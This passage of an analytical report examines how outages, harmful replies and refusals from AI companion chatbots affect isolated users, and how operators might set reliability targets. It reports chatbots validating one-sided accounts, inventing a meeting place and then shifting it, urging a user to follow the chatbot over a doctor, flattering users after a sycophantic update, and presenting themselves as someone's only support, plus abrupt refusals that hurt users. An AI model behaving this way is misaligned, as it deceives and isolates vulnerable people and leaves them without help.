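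These posts are good evidence that outages upset some people a great deal, but they cannot show how many. Even if a different person wrote each of the 1,000 posts, they would be 0.04% of the forum's users, and people who are upset or annoyed are more likely to post than others. The writers diagnosed themselves, sometimes perhaps as a joke, and the Institute did not follow up to see whether their distress continued after service was restored.

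For users who have nobody else, the posts are an even poorer guide. Someone who complains on a forum and gets sympathetic replies has found other people to talk to. Doreen doesn't use Reddit, so the count would not include her, however bad her night was.

People who understand the technology may still be distressed by an outage. In the later of the two Reddit studies by Namvarpour and colleagues, users described guilt, grief and distress over their companions even though they knew these were artificial. Citing earlier work, the researchers also note that an outage can feel like a disruption to a relationship rather than a technical fault.

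Experiments can avoid some of the problems with forum posts. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which the Institute ran with the University of Oxford, participants rated every Friday, from 0 to 100, how sad they were that the week's conversations with the AI had finished. The ratings rose by about 2 points a week, with most of the rise in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Participants whose model sought a relationship with them rated their sadness about 6 points higher, averaged over the month, than those whose model avoided one.

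At the end of the month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their sadness ratings averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, so the researchers compared the results with a second trial in which people had talked to the AI only once. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

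These results show that attachment can build within weeks, even among ordinary members of the public who talk to an AI for five to ten minutes a day. They are much weaker evidence about outages. All participants knew when the conversations would stop, so the ending was closer to a planned shutdown than to a sudden failure. The researchers measured loneliness, depression and wellbeing in the last session, before anyone had spent a day without the AI. Participants who missed it could also use ChatGPT the next day.

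Another experiment took AI away from regular users, who became slightly less lonely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service web addresses, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for lapses. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group's loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. The researchers found no significant change in their emotional state.

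The experiment offers little evidence that occasional outages do lonely users good, because its participants were so unlike Doreen. All of them had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and they knew how long they would go without it. Someone who depends on AI for comfort would probably refuse that offer. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

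The benefit seems to have come through other people. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 18.8% of the answers described seeking more contact with others. In 7.7%, participants said they had turned to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. In an exploratory analysis, participants who spent more time socialising in the first week tended to be less lonely at the end. Someone with no relatives or friends to ask would lose the AI without gaining this contact. Even in the 14-day group, 8.8% of the answers described social lives that had become worse, or better in some ways and worse in others.

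There is fair evidence that some people find an outage distressing and that others manage well without AI for two weeks. None of these studies looked at how an unplanned failure affects people who have nobody else to turn to.

### When the line to urgent help fails

None of them covers a person who needed urgent help during the outage either. The nearest comparison is the failure of emergency phone lines, which people also call because they expect someone to answer.

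On 1 December 2022, voice calls to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, failed across the country for much of the day. Federal officials attributed the outage to a cyberattack on Intrado, a company that helped carry the calls. Callers heard a recorded message about the outage but could still reach counsellors by text or online chat. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, later required phone companies to report 988 outages to it.

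The 988 outage resembles an AI outage mainly in structure. One supplier's failure took down a national phone line, much as one model provider's failure can take down every app that depends on it. But 988 had other channels that still worked and a message telling callers something was wrong, whereas a chatbot that only shows a spinning icon gives its user neither. The comparison is weaker for harm, because everyone who calls a crisis line is seeking help with a crisis or is worried about someone else's, and most messages to a companion app have nothing to do with a crisis. An operator should assume that, with enough users, a few will be in crisis during any long outage, but should not infer from 988 that each hour of downtime puts thousands of lives at risk.

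On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian phone company, stopped many of its customers from reaching 000, the national emergency number. The fault lasted more than half a day and mainly affected South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. More than 400 emergency calls failed, and the authorities linked at least two deaths to the outage.

Ordinary calls still went through, so the network looked healthy. Optus's monitoring raised no alarm, and staff did not act on the first complaints from customers. Australian phones are supposed to switch to a rival network if their own cannot carry an emergency call, but this failed for hundreds of calls. An independent review for the company, led by Kerry Schott, found that staff had made mistakes in carrying out the upgrade and that the company had responded too slowly.

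Much of this could happen to an AI service. A routine change could break a function that few people use on a given day but that matters enormously to those who do. The backup would not start, because the main system would still appear to be running. Total message volume would barely change, so an operator that watched only that figure would miss the failure, as Optus did.

How relevant the Optus deaths are to an AI system depends on what the system does. Doreen's chatbot cannot send an ambulance, and during an outage she can still call one if she can reach a phone. She would mostly lose comfort and advice, though that might include the advice to call. The failure of an automated check-in service would be much more like the Optus outage. If Doreen's family had arranged a daily call that alerts a neighbour whenever she doesn't pick up, and a software update stopped the calls, she could lie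 on the bathroom floor while her family and the neighbour took the lack of an alert to mean that she was well.

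## Wrong replies and refusals when nobody else can correct them

During an outage, Doreen knows she has no answer, but a failed reply looks like an answer, so she may act on it. How much harm the reply does depends on whether anyone corrects it.

Suppose Doreen tells the chatbot that her son has not rung for six weeks because he is tired of her. The chatbot replies that this must hurt and that she deserves better. A sister might have pointed out that he was moving house. The chatbot has only Doreen's account, and she left out the move because she didn't think it mattered. She raises the subject again the next week, and the chatbot builds on what she said before. After a month of this, the rift is an established fact in their conversations, and when her son finally rings, she doesn't answer.

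Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had noticed this kind of distortion themselves. They saw that the chatbot validated the one side of a quarrel it was given, but they kept using the chatbot.

Repetition can even keep a false claim believable after the user finds evidence against it. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that a chatbot told Micky Small her soulmate would be waiting on a certain date at a particular bench in a nature reserve. She visited the place beforehand and found no bench. The chatbot replied that it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. Small may well have had friends she could ask, but in that conversation the only explanation for the missing bench came from the chatbot that had invented it.

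A chatbot can also persuade a user to ignore their only remaining adviser. For *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held long conversations with five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI, posing as someone unhappy with an antidepressant. At first, the characters discouraged stopping it abruptly. Two later supported coming off it under the chatbot's supervision and supplied a personal plan, and one of those two encouraged the user to follow the chatbot instead of the doctor. Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but a patient whose only human contact is a doctor would have nobody left to correct the chatbot if she took that advice.

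### What a second adviser is worth

Suppose that 0.5% of a chatbot's replies in sensitive exchanges are harmful, and that a person has 200 such exchanges a year, or about four a week. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 = 63%

If the person also has another adviser who independently catches 70% of the harmful replies before they do damage, the rate that gets through falls to 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.15%, and the yearly chance of harm falls to 26%.

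An adviser can catch only the harmful replies she hears about, so if the person mentions half of these exchanges to her, she catches 35% of the harmful replies overall.

| Share of harmful replies the adviser catches | Rate that gets through | Chance of at least one in 200 exchanges |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (no adviser) | 0.5% | 63% |
| 35% | 0.325% | 48% |
| 70% | 0.15% | 26% |

A sister who checks the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot is little help, because she will probably get the same mistake back.

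Harmful replies probably do not occur at random, although the formula assumes they do. Suppose the model is dangerously wrong about only one illness, which one user in ten has, and 5% of its replies to those users are harmful. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but only about 10% of users ever get a harmful reply. Those users get ten a year on average, and someone with no other source of advice may take the repetition as confirmation.

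The 0.5% is invented. Published evaluations give much higher failure rates, but they use deliberately difficult cases and often count an incomplete reply as a partial failure, so their results do not belong in this formula. They are more useful for showing which mistakes current models make.

### How current models answer people in crisis

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. They also decided what a good reply to each should contain, by revising a list drafted by a language model and weighting each item by importance. A panel of three language models marked the replies of 25 models. The best, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the available weight, and the median model earned 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, largely because it often failed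 to recognise that the user was in crisis.

The models seldom wrote anything harmful. More often, they recognised the crisis but left out a practical step, such as pointing to the right crisis service. They missed at least one such step in 35.3% of the conversations in which they met every criterion for recognising the crisis. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. Together, these figures imply that the models offered no route at all in about 2% of the conversations in which they recognised the crisis. That omission probably leaves someone who lives alone and confides only in the chatbot without help, whereas someone with a partner in the next room may still get it.

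Calming the situation was a more widespread weakness, and the median model earned only 46.0% of the weight for it. Scores also did not rise much with the danger, as models did about as well when the user was planning self-harm as when the user was already acting on a plan.

These scores are more useful for finding a model's weak points than for deciding whether it is safe. Longer replies tend to score higher, which may have helped the leading model, and the researchers found only weak evidence that the score tracks clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. Some omissions may also be defensible. When the researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had missed, the models mostly still chose their own and often gave reasons for leaving the item out, though clinicians would need to judge whether those reasons are good.

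One model's service returned nothing in 7.5% of the conversations. The rate was 34.2% in a category for escalating distress, but only 0.8% in conversations about planning suicide. A test that only checks for dangerous text would count every empty reply as a pass, while the user would see what looks like an outage.

Most tests stop once the chatbot has recommended help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after the user refuses it in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. One of the scripted refusals, "you're the only one I can actually talk to", is roughly what an isolated user might write.

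All 17 chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after the user refused once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept it up through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Eight of the chatbots dropped it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of the same chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A person with nobody else is badly placed to resist that offer, and accepting it makes them even more dependent on the chatbot, with no other support if it fails.

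Persistence alone isn't a good measure of care, though. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but they rarely recommended help. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help (2%) asked what was stopping them. For an isolated person, the answer may be the most useful thing the chatbot could learn.

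An earlier test of Claude seems to conflict with these results. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, used accounts for fictional 13- to 17-year-olds and found that Claude kept offering crisis resources when testers pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media tested the consumer product, which lets users call or text a crisis line from the app. Nepal and colleagues tested the models through an API, with no added instructions or safety features. A small company that builds an app on one of these models starts with something much closer to what Nepal and colleagues tested.

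AI systems seem to be getting better at recognizing suicide risk. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports this finding from Transluce, an AI research lab, and it is consistent with the near-perfect first replies that Nepal and colleagues recorded.

Progress in replying to messages about suicide may not extend to related subjects. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared general-purpose models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 gave harmful replies to between 8.2% and 12.7% of test messages about self-harm and suicide. For eating disorders, the range was 35.1% to 40.1%. Ash did significantly better on both subjects, but DeepSeek V3 did better than Ash on substance abuse. An operator therefore has to test each subject its users are likely to raise, whichever kind of model it chooses.

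### What happens as conversations get longer

In August 2025 OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how quickly the decline happens. A language model played 50 fictional patients, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. Each conversation ended early if a judge, also a language model, decided that the chatbot had crossed a boundary. When the patient followed a fixed script that gradually increased the pressure, the first crossing came at turn 9.2 on average. When the patient adapted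 to each reply and targeted its weaknesses, the average was turn 4.6.

The most common boundary crossing was a promise of certainty, such as telling a frightened person that they would definitely be fine. The researchers also mention that someone in distress can take "I'll always be here" for a promise. A service that is down for several hours a month can't keep that promise.

The three models are now old, and the patients' scripts were designed to make them fail. Each conversation stopped at the first crossing, so the study also cannot show whether replies keep getting worse after that.

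Medical advice can go wrong much sooner. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 conversations of three messages each, in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The first reply was safe in 2,915 conversations, but 61.4% of those later included an unsafe reply, usually the next one. Follow-up questions that compared the user with other people drew unsafe guidance 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for questions about getting hold of a medicine. An automated judge labelled the replies, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Doreen could easily make such a comparison without trying to get round any safeguard. If told to check with a pharmacist, she might reply that her husband took the same tablets for years.

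Rein and colleagues also found lower scores in conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%). They do not attribute the gap to length, because the longer conversations may have been harder.

Developers report progress on this problem. In Anthropic's own tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A rate above 95% can't rise by half, so the two figures must come from different tests. OpenAI did not give the starting rate for the second test.

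The May update also dealt with risk that builds up across separate conversations. A model now writes short, temporary notes about serious earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use when a later request would look harmless by itself. OpenAI says this improved safe replies in such suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. Someone with no friend who would remember those earlier conversations depends on the notes being right. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

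### How often people have these conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

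OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. Of that many users, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people a week and 0.07% is about 630,000. If its users resembled ChatGPT's, a service with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 people showing signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and an operator that advertises to lonely people should expect more.

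Combining these numbers with OpenAI's test results would not give a sound estimate of how many people get bad replies. The GPT-5 model of October 2025 complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for its predecessor. But OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use. The standard is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

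### Refusals and hotline messages

A refusal may pass a safety test without helping the person who asked. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. Chatbots had refused 13 of the users. When one man remarked that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side. Another man said of being refused, "I felt like I was losing a friend".

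Refusals can do more harm to people who already expect rejection. One professional thought a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning that a refusal intended to keep someone safe hurts them by ending what had felt like a therapeutic conversation. The idea is plausible, especially for somebody with no friend to ring afterwards, but neither study measured how often this happens or how long the effect lasts.

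The survey responses were milder than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with a midpoint of 4, users gave refusals an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. The two groups combined rated the long-term effects (4.07) as better than the short-term ones (3.49). The examples they rated came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so refusals in general may be less unpleasant than these.

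The case for sending people to a hotline is strong. The professionals generally supported referrals because they considered a model's output too unpredictable for a crisis. A trained counsellor can assess how much danger someone is in and help arrange care. A hotline also gives an isolated person an adviser who is independent of the model, which they otherwise lack. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

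But a referral only helps if the person uses it. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis-line information while searching online about suicide then called. One woman told Tang and colleagues that she avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a call might bring the police to her home. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help, though he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

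An operator should therefore keep the hotline referral but not make it the whole reply. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused, to blame its own limits instead of the user, and to stay in the conversation. It would also be sensible for the chatbot to ask what keeps the person from calling. There is little evidence for any of this yet, since no study here tested whether gentler wording leads more people to seek help.

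The scoring should also change to count both harmful replies and excessive refusals as failures, as Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends. If a test counts only harmful replies, an operator can get a perfect score with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive message.

### Sophie Rottenberg

A person with close friends and family can still have nobody to correct a chatbot's replies if they confide only in the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, had left her job and moved in with her parents in the autumn of 2024. She had a close friend and a therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. She told none of them how bad things had become but, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she did tell a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, which she had set up with instructions from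 Reddit. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her family learned of the conversations months later, when her friend asked to look at her laptop and found a record of nearly 1,800 pages.

Rottenberg would almost certainly have passed the Lubben scale, a questionnaire that counts relatives and friends. But she
discussed the subject that mattered most only with the chatbot. She had several good advisers, but in the earlier arithmetic their chance of catching a bad reply was zero, because she never told them about the conversations.

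Not all of Harry's replies were bad. When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, it urged her to seek professional help, suggested a safety plan and referred her to the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she called. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the long bulleted advice was easy to ignore, and faults the chatbot for never assessing how likely her daughter was to act on those thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist or anyone else. In September 2026, chatbots still asked about such barriers in only 2% of replies that urged someone to get help.

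Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that she might be alive. She may be right, but nobody can establish this from a single case, and people hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before chatbots existed. The record does show that a chatbot can know about a danger for months while a therapist and two attentive parents do not. (OpenAI has since added an optional feature that can alert a contact the user has chosen, after staff have reviewed the case.)

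### A bad update on a working service

Sometimes a whole service starts giving worse replies at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT stayed online and kept answering throughout.

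The cause was partly how OpenAI scored replies during training. A model learns to produce replies that earn high scores, and for this update OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company believes that adding these ratings and making other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

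The checks before release missed the problem for much the same reason. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the test and trial results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

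By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even if the bad period ended with Sunday's change, it had lasted about two days for all users. That is roughly six times ChatGPT's recorded downtime in the 90 days to early September 2026, but an availability figure would not include it.

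Two days is a quick recovery, and OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users whose feedback could alert it. Many of them could compare notes or show a ridiculous reply to a friend, but Doreen could not. If the chatbot had told her that week that she was right to stop answering her son's calls, she would probably have thought the chatbot was being unusually understanding.

Users' ratings and improving moods may also mislead an operator. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects people's own reports on their chatbot conversations, includes an exchange that looked productive and that the user rated well. Only a later note on the outcome showed that it had failed. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that people who discuss emotional matters with Claude tend to become more positive during the conversation. That may well be a sign of good support,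 but a flattering model could produce the same result. To tell the two apart, an operator needs people to read samples of the replies and to ask users some days later what they did with the advice.

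## Deciding how reliable the system must be

No operator can prevent every outage and every bad reply, so it has to decide how many of each it will accept. A single availability figure for the whole service is a poor way to do this because some failures do much more harm than others. Doreen can bear a night without conversation much more easily than a day lying on the bathroom floor. The operator should list what can go wrong with comfort, advice and noticing, and rate how much each failure would harm a user who has nobody else. It should then set a reliability target for each failure, meaning a rate it commits to stay under, and write down its reasons.

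### Listing the hazards

One of the simplest methods for this is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used for decades. A team lists the ways a product could fail and works out the effects of each failure. Some teams go through the product part by part, but for an AI companion it is better to go through the functions users rely on, because a list of parts leaves out any function that nobody built.

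Suppose a company sells a companion app for older people who live alone, and Doreen's son buys it for her. It chats with her in the evenings, answers everyday questions, and alerts a neighbour if she has not replied to its morning greeting by noon. The team would take these steps:

1. Write down what Doreen relies on the app for. It answers when she is frightened at night, it gives advice that is safe to follow without a second opinion, and it sends somebody round if she goes silent.
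2. Ask how each function could fail. The alert might never go out, go out a day late, reach a neighbour who has moved away, or go out by mistake so often that the neighbour stops coming.
3. Follow each failure until something stops it. "She would ring her son" counts only if the team has checked that she would and that he would answer.
4. Rate the severity of the result, once for a user with other people around and once for Doreen.
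5. Estimate how often the failure will happen, and who would notice it.

Part of the result might look like this, on a scale from 1 (annoyance) to 5 (death). The ratings are illustrative.

| Job | Failure | Severity with others around | Severity for Doreen | Who would notice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Comfort | No reply at three in the morning | 1 | 2 | Doreen, at once |
| Comfort | App forgets her husband's name | 1 | 2 | Doreen, but not the company |
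| Advice | Wrong answer about a medicine | 2 | 4 | Probably nobody |
| Advice | Reply to a suicidal message offers no route to help | 4 | 5 | Probably nobody |
| Noticing | No alert after a fall | 3 | 5 | Nobody, perhaps for days |

The company should set its targets from Doreen's ratings. If it averaged the ratings of all its users, the many who have a sister or a flatmate to turn to would lower every average, and the alert would look like a minor feature.

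Traditional FMEA then multiplies severity, frequency and difficulty of detection into one score, and the team works on the highest scores first. This can rank a minor failure above a serious one. Suppose the app often forgets the husband's name (severity 2, frequency 5, detection 3), while the alert hardly ever fails (severity 5, frequency 1, detection 5). The forgotten name scores 30 and the missed alert 25. It is safer to sort the list by severity and use the other two numbers only to order failures of equal severity.

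The method also covers failures one at a time, so the team has to add combinations of failures. For example, a storm that cuts the power can both stop Doreen's broadband and make her trip in the dark.

### From a rating to a target

A severity rating does not say how often a failure may happen. For that, the company has to decide how much harm it will accept and work backwards:

highest acceptable failure rate = harms accepted per year ÷ (occasions per year × chance that a failure causes the harm)

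Suppose the company has 10,000 users like Doreen, and that 300 of them a year fall and cannot reach a phone. Suppose also that half of the missed alerts would end in death or serious injury, and that the company will accept one such case in ten years, or 0.1 a year. The alert may then fail in at most 0.1 ÷ (300 × 0.5) = 0.067% of these falls, or one in 1,500.

The reliability target can be much looser for comforting users. If 10,000 users each write on 50 nights a year, that makes 500,000 nights. A company that accepts failure on 5,000 of those nights a year, one for every two users, can set the maximum failure rate at 1%.

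All these inputs are invented, and how much harm to accept is a moral choice that the company cannot derive from a formula. ISO 14971, the main international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to ISO's summary (2019).

A target is also of little use if the company cannot tell whether the system meets it. When a test produces no failures, the company can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 divided by the number of trials. It would therefore need about 4,500 test alerts without a failure to support a target of one failed alert in 1,500, and software can send that many in a night. A target of 0.2% for failed crisis replies would need about 1,500 realistic conversations without a failure, and a qualified person has to judge each one.

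The company should keep all this in a log. Each entry should include the hazard, both severity ratings, the target, the evidence and guesses behind it, the name of whoever approved it, and a review date. Whoever reviews the entry a year later will want to know whether the figure of 300 falls came from data or was a guess.

### Five hundred crises

The 1% target for night-time chat is too loose if people in crisis use the same chat. Suppose the 10,000 users write to the companion during 500 crises a year. This number is also invented, but it is not absurd. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, about 15 of the 10,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, or 780 over a year if nobody was counted in more than one week.

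If crises and outages are independent, the number of crises that get no adequate reply is

crises × [(1 − availability) + (availability × failed-reply rate)]

At 99.4% availability, which claude.ai recorded in the summer of 2026, three of the 500 crises each year happen during an outage. At 99.99%, one crisis happens during an outage every 20 years. If 2% of crisis replies fail, about ten people a year get a bad reply.

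| Availability | Failed crisis replies | Crises during an outage | Crises with a failed reply | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.4% | 2% | 3 | 9.9 | 12.9 |
| 99.99% | 2% | 0.05 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 99.4% | 1% | 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 99.99% | 1% | 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

To raise uptime from 99.4% to 99.99%, the company must cut yearly downtime from about 53 hours to 53 minutes, and ten crises still go wrong. Halving the failed replies helps more, and even reducing them from 2% to about 1.4% would match the whole gain from better uptime. Failed replies remain the larger problem until their rate falls to roughly 0.6%, the current downtime rate.

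The 2% is close to the share of recognised crises in which models on DistressBench offered no route to human help. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, but it would be much higher if the company also counted replies that left out one useful step. Not every inadequate reply or outage leads to a death. Some of these people will get through the night anyway, and some of those caught in an outage will ring a crisis line because they can see that the app is down.

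The count also leaves out people who cannot write. A companion without an alert misses all 300 falls in the earlier calculation, however good its uptime and replies. A service like this one should probably spend money first on detecting when someone needs help but cannot write, then on crisis replies, and last on the final fraction of a per cent of availability.

### If outages cause crises

This assumes that crises are no more likely during an outage than at other times. That is doubtful, because an event that upsets many people can also overload the service. If crises were twice as common during outages, six would happen during an outage instead of three, but the order of priorities would not change.

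It might not hold if the outages themselves cause crises. Suppose the 53 hours of yearly downtime come as 50 outages of about an hour each, and 2,000 people try to write during each one. People then fail to get through 100,000 times a year. The result depends on how often one of those failures causes a crisis that the person would not otherwise have had.

| Chance that being unable to get through sets off a crisis | Extra crises | All crises during outages | Crises with a failed reply |
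|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 103 | 10 |

Outages do more harm than failed replies if they cause more than about seven extra crises, or one for every 14,000 occasions. Nobody knows whether the true chance is higher or lower. The angry and miserable posts during Character.AI's outages show that some people suffer, but a chance of one in 14,000 is far too small to estimate from a forum.

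An operator can look for the effect in its own records by comparing the number of crisis messages in the hours after an outage with the number in the same hours of other weeks. Some of any increase will come from people who had to wait to write, so the operator should also check whether the total for the whole day rises. Until it has this data, it has a reason to aim for better availability than the simple count suggests. It should also aim to have fewer long outages, since a one-minute interruption presumably frightens hardly anyone.

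### What regulators ask of existing lifelines

Other services already have users who would be in danger if nobody answered, and some of their rules are decades old.

Social alarms are the nearest equivalent to an AI companion that notices when something is wrong. An older person presses a button on a pendant or wall unit and speaks to someone at a receiving centre. The European standard EN 50134 covers the whole system. Its first part, CENELEC's *Alarm systems* (2002), requires the system to detect and report faults that affect the transmission of alarms, confirm that an alarm has arrived, log every alarm and fault, and have backup receiving centres. The part on communications, CENELEC's *Alarm systems* (2021), adds minimum requirements for availability, monitoring and transmission time. It also covers alarms that software triggers by combining data from several sources, which is roughly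 what an AI system would do if it inferred a fall from silence and an unopened door.

*Digital Social Alarm Protocol Guidance*, from the British telecare trade body TSA, recommends that each alarm automatically make a test call to the receiving centre every day, and that staff get a report at least daily of the alarms that failed to call. The test call carries only data, so somebody must also test the voice line with the user every month. The alarm unit has at least 24 hours of battery power, but TSA warns that a home broadband router normally has none. A power cut can therefore still stop the alarm from reaching the centre, and it can cut off a companion on Doreen's tablet in the same way.

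The rules for landlines depend on whether a customer has an alternative. British phone companies are moving customers to lines that run over broadband and stop working in a power cut. In 2011 the regulator, Ofcom, expected everyone on the new fibre lines to have a backup battery. By 2018 most people had a mobile, and Ofcom's *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2018) narrowed the protection to people who depend on their landline. Phone companies must have a way for customers to reach the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut, offer it free to those at risk, and take steps to identify them. Ofcom estimated that about two million adults had a landline at home and no mobile.

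Some companies objected that they should only have to explain the risk and let customers buy their own protection. Verizon pointed out that an hour's battery at home is useless if the power cut also disables equipment in the street. Ofcom kept the hour in its guidance. The guidance is not binding, but the duty it is based on is, and UK Government's *Communication providers* (2025) lists the free hour of backup power among the things that phone companies must provide.

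American rules put more weight on reporting. Under the FCC's *Ensuring the Reliability and Resiliency of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2024), phone companies must report any outage, including a partial failure, that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes lost). They must also tell the federal agencies behind the crisis line and the organisation that runs it, so that these bodies can direct callers elsewhere. The rules took effect on 15 April 2025, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's notice *New 911 and 988 Outage Reporting Requirements Take Effect*. For 911, the general emergency number, companies must warn the affected call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage, according to the consultancy Vantage Point.

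The Veterans Crisis Line wanted the FCC to require reports of shorter outages, because as many as three people may die by suicide in 30 minutes. The FCC said it could not tell whether the extra reports would justify the burden, and kept the threshold it already used for 911. An operator may disagree with that decision, but the FCC recorded both the objection and its reason for overruling it.

An AI companion should not copy the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. With 10,000 users, an outage would have to last 90 minutes to reach it, and with 1,000 users it would have to last 15 hours. Comms Council UK (2026) describes a similar measure, "user-hours lost", in Ofcom's resilience guidance of June 2026. Such totals are sensible for deciding which fault in a national network to repair first, but they count an hour lost by Doreen the same as an hour lost by someone who has a husband and other apps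 to turn to.

The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) extends 911 reliability rules to several kinds of intermediary, including companies that locate callers and companies that connect old networks to new ones. Since 2013, the rules had required companies at the core of the 911 network to work towards removing single points of failure, monitor their networks and provide backup power. But as 911 moved to internet technology, large outages too often began with companies the rules didn't cover. A companion app also depends on an intermediary, the company that rents it a model, so reliability targets for the app mean little if the contract with that company has none.

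### Which rules bind an AI companion

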